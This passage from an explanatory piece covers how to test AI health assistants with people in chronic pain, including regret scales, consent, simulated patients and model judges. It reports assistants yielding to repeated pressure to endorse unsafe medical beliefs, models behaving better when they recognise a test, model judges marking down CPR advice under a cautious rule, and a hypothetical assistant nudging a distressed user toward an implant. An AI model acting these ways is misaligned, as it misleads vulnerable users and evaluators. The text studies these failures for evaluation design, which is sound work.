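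The Decision Regret Scale has five statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Researchers reverse the scores for the two negatively worded statements, take the average, subtract 1 and multiply by 25, which gives a score from 0 to 100. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports that the scale's original validation did not check whether people give stable answers over time. Regret can grow, as *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* points out, so a trial should measure it more than once. The same study notes that the scale is mainly about the option and its outcome, so it could miss resentment about how the assistant behaved.

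A regret score means little without a comparison group. Patients in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* had an average score of 11.7, and 43% scored zero, which leaves little room to show that an assistant reduced regret. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* surveyed 1,373 Canadians and found an average of 28.8, with about half scoring above 25. That survey asked about people's most difficult decision, which partly explains the higher scores. If half the patients in a chronic pain trial had substantial regret, the assistant might not have caused it.

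To test whether people's choices fit their values, researchers can ask them before the trial what matters to them, test their knowledge of the options, and check whether their choice matches their answers. They should ask about values again on a day when the person's pain or distress is bad, and report how well the choice fits each set of answers. To test whether people later endorse what happened, researchers should ask separately about the choice and the conversation with the AI. They should ask on an ordinary day before the person takes any lasting step, and again months later.

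People's opinions of the assistant can depend on how they feel at the time. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who used language models, one participant wrote on a bad day that they were already impatient and found the model's answers rambling. A trial that collected ratings only at night might favour the assistant that wrote least.

### Studying people in pain

Researchers have good reasons to be careful about recruiting people who are suffering. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people written scenarios instead of studying real patients, to limit the risks. They acknowledge that this left out the urgency and stress of having the symptoms. But even if nobody studies people in pain, companies will still offer them AI assistants, and any harm will happen without consent, a comparison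 group or anyone watching for it.

Researchers could ask for consent on an ordinary day, when people have time to read about the study and ask questions. When a person was later in pain or distress, the assistant would briefly check that they still wanted to take part. A refusal then should always count, even if the person had insisted when calm that they would want to continue. Holding them to the earlier agreement would turn it into a Ulysses contract for the researchers' benefit.

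Nobody should have to wait for relief because of the study. The assistant would give urgent advice and the out-of-hours number before asking any research questions, and participants could complete the longer scales the next day. A clinician would need to be on call to respond to signs of an emergency and messages about suicide. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group is waiting longer for relief or suffering more harm.

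Researchers should not give people in pain an assistant that tries to manipulate them. They can study manipulation with volunteers and invented products, as the Google DeepMind team did. They can also learn something about lasting decisions, without putting anyone at risk, by asking people with chronic pain to make hypothetical choices about implants on good days and bad ones. If a participant asks for a real referral at night, the assistant should pass on the request, and the clinic should confirm it with the participant on an ordinary day before booking surgery.

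The data also need protection, because a record of the hours and pain levels at which people say yes would be valuable to anyone selling treatments. A device maker should not pay for the trial or see individual conversations. Participants should get the same payment whatever they choose and whether or not they finish.

### What can mislead a tester

Testing with *simulated patients* costs little and makes nobody suffer, but they can behave very differently from real people. When Bean and colleagues gave whole scenarios directly to three models, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models for help named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, partly because they left out important details or did not take up the models' correct suggestions. The researchers then replaced the people with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7%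 of cases. The simulated patients' performance on a scenario did not predict how well real people did on it.

Tests that use simulated people in distress can be misleading. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared ten sets of counselling conversations, some between real people and others partly or wholly written by models. In the real conversations, what the counsellor had just done helped to predict how distressed the other person would be next. This link was generally much weaker in the conversations that models had written, and instructions to make the patient respond more closely to the counsellor barely strengthened it. A simulated Mara might therefore calm down as the conversation went on, whatever the assistant wrote, which would hide both the harm of pressure and the benefit of kindness.

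*Models acting as judges* do well when the question is clear. Peng and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide whether the doctor had agreed to the patient's request, and the panel's verdicts on 95 conversations almost always matched those of two physicians. Judging whether an answer follows a subtle rule is harder. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used models to judge whether answers followed AI companies' published rules. Under one of OpenAI's rules, assistants had to prevent imminent harm, but also give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. The judges marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life.

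Something similar could easily happen in the paired test. If the rule were "do not encourage lasting decisions when someone is distressed", a model judge might penalise the assistant for telling Mara that surgeons can remove a stimulator, even though this corrects a false belief. Clinicians and people with chronic pain should check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some where it passed the answer.

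Models that recognise a test may behave better than they do with real users. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though not as well as people could. A neat medical case followed by one question is easy to recognise as a test. The tester could instead base the messages on real ones, with the writers' permission, and keep their spelling mistakes and digressions. Companies could also check real conversations, using privacy protections like those in the study of Claude's conversations, to see whether their assistants recommend lasting treatments more often to distressed users than to others. This would not be a controlled comparison, but a much larger difference in real conversations than in the test would suggest that the test makes the assistant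 look better than it is.

A test that uses only single messages can make a model look safe when it would give in to repeated pressure. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 conversations in which a user repeatedly pressed the model to agree with an unsafe medical belief. The models agreed 5.9% of the time after the first message, 58.5% after the second and 75.7% after the fifth. The researchers wrote the user's messages in advance, so a good answer could not persuade the user, as it might a real person.

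Five messages are still only one conversation, and Mara may use her assistant for months. The pressure can also come from the assistant. If it politely and accurately mentions the stimulator once a night, each conversation may pass when judged alone, but 20 mentions in a month could wear her down. A tester could simulate a month of conversations in which Mara declines the stimulator in the first week, then count how often the assistant raises it again and check whether it does so mostly on bad nights. Clinicians would need to read the whole month, because if Mara keeps asking about the stimulator on good days and bad, an assistant that keeps changing the subject is also failing her.
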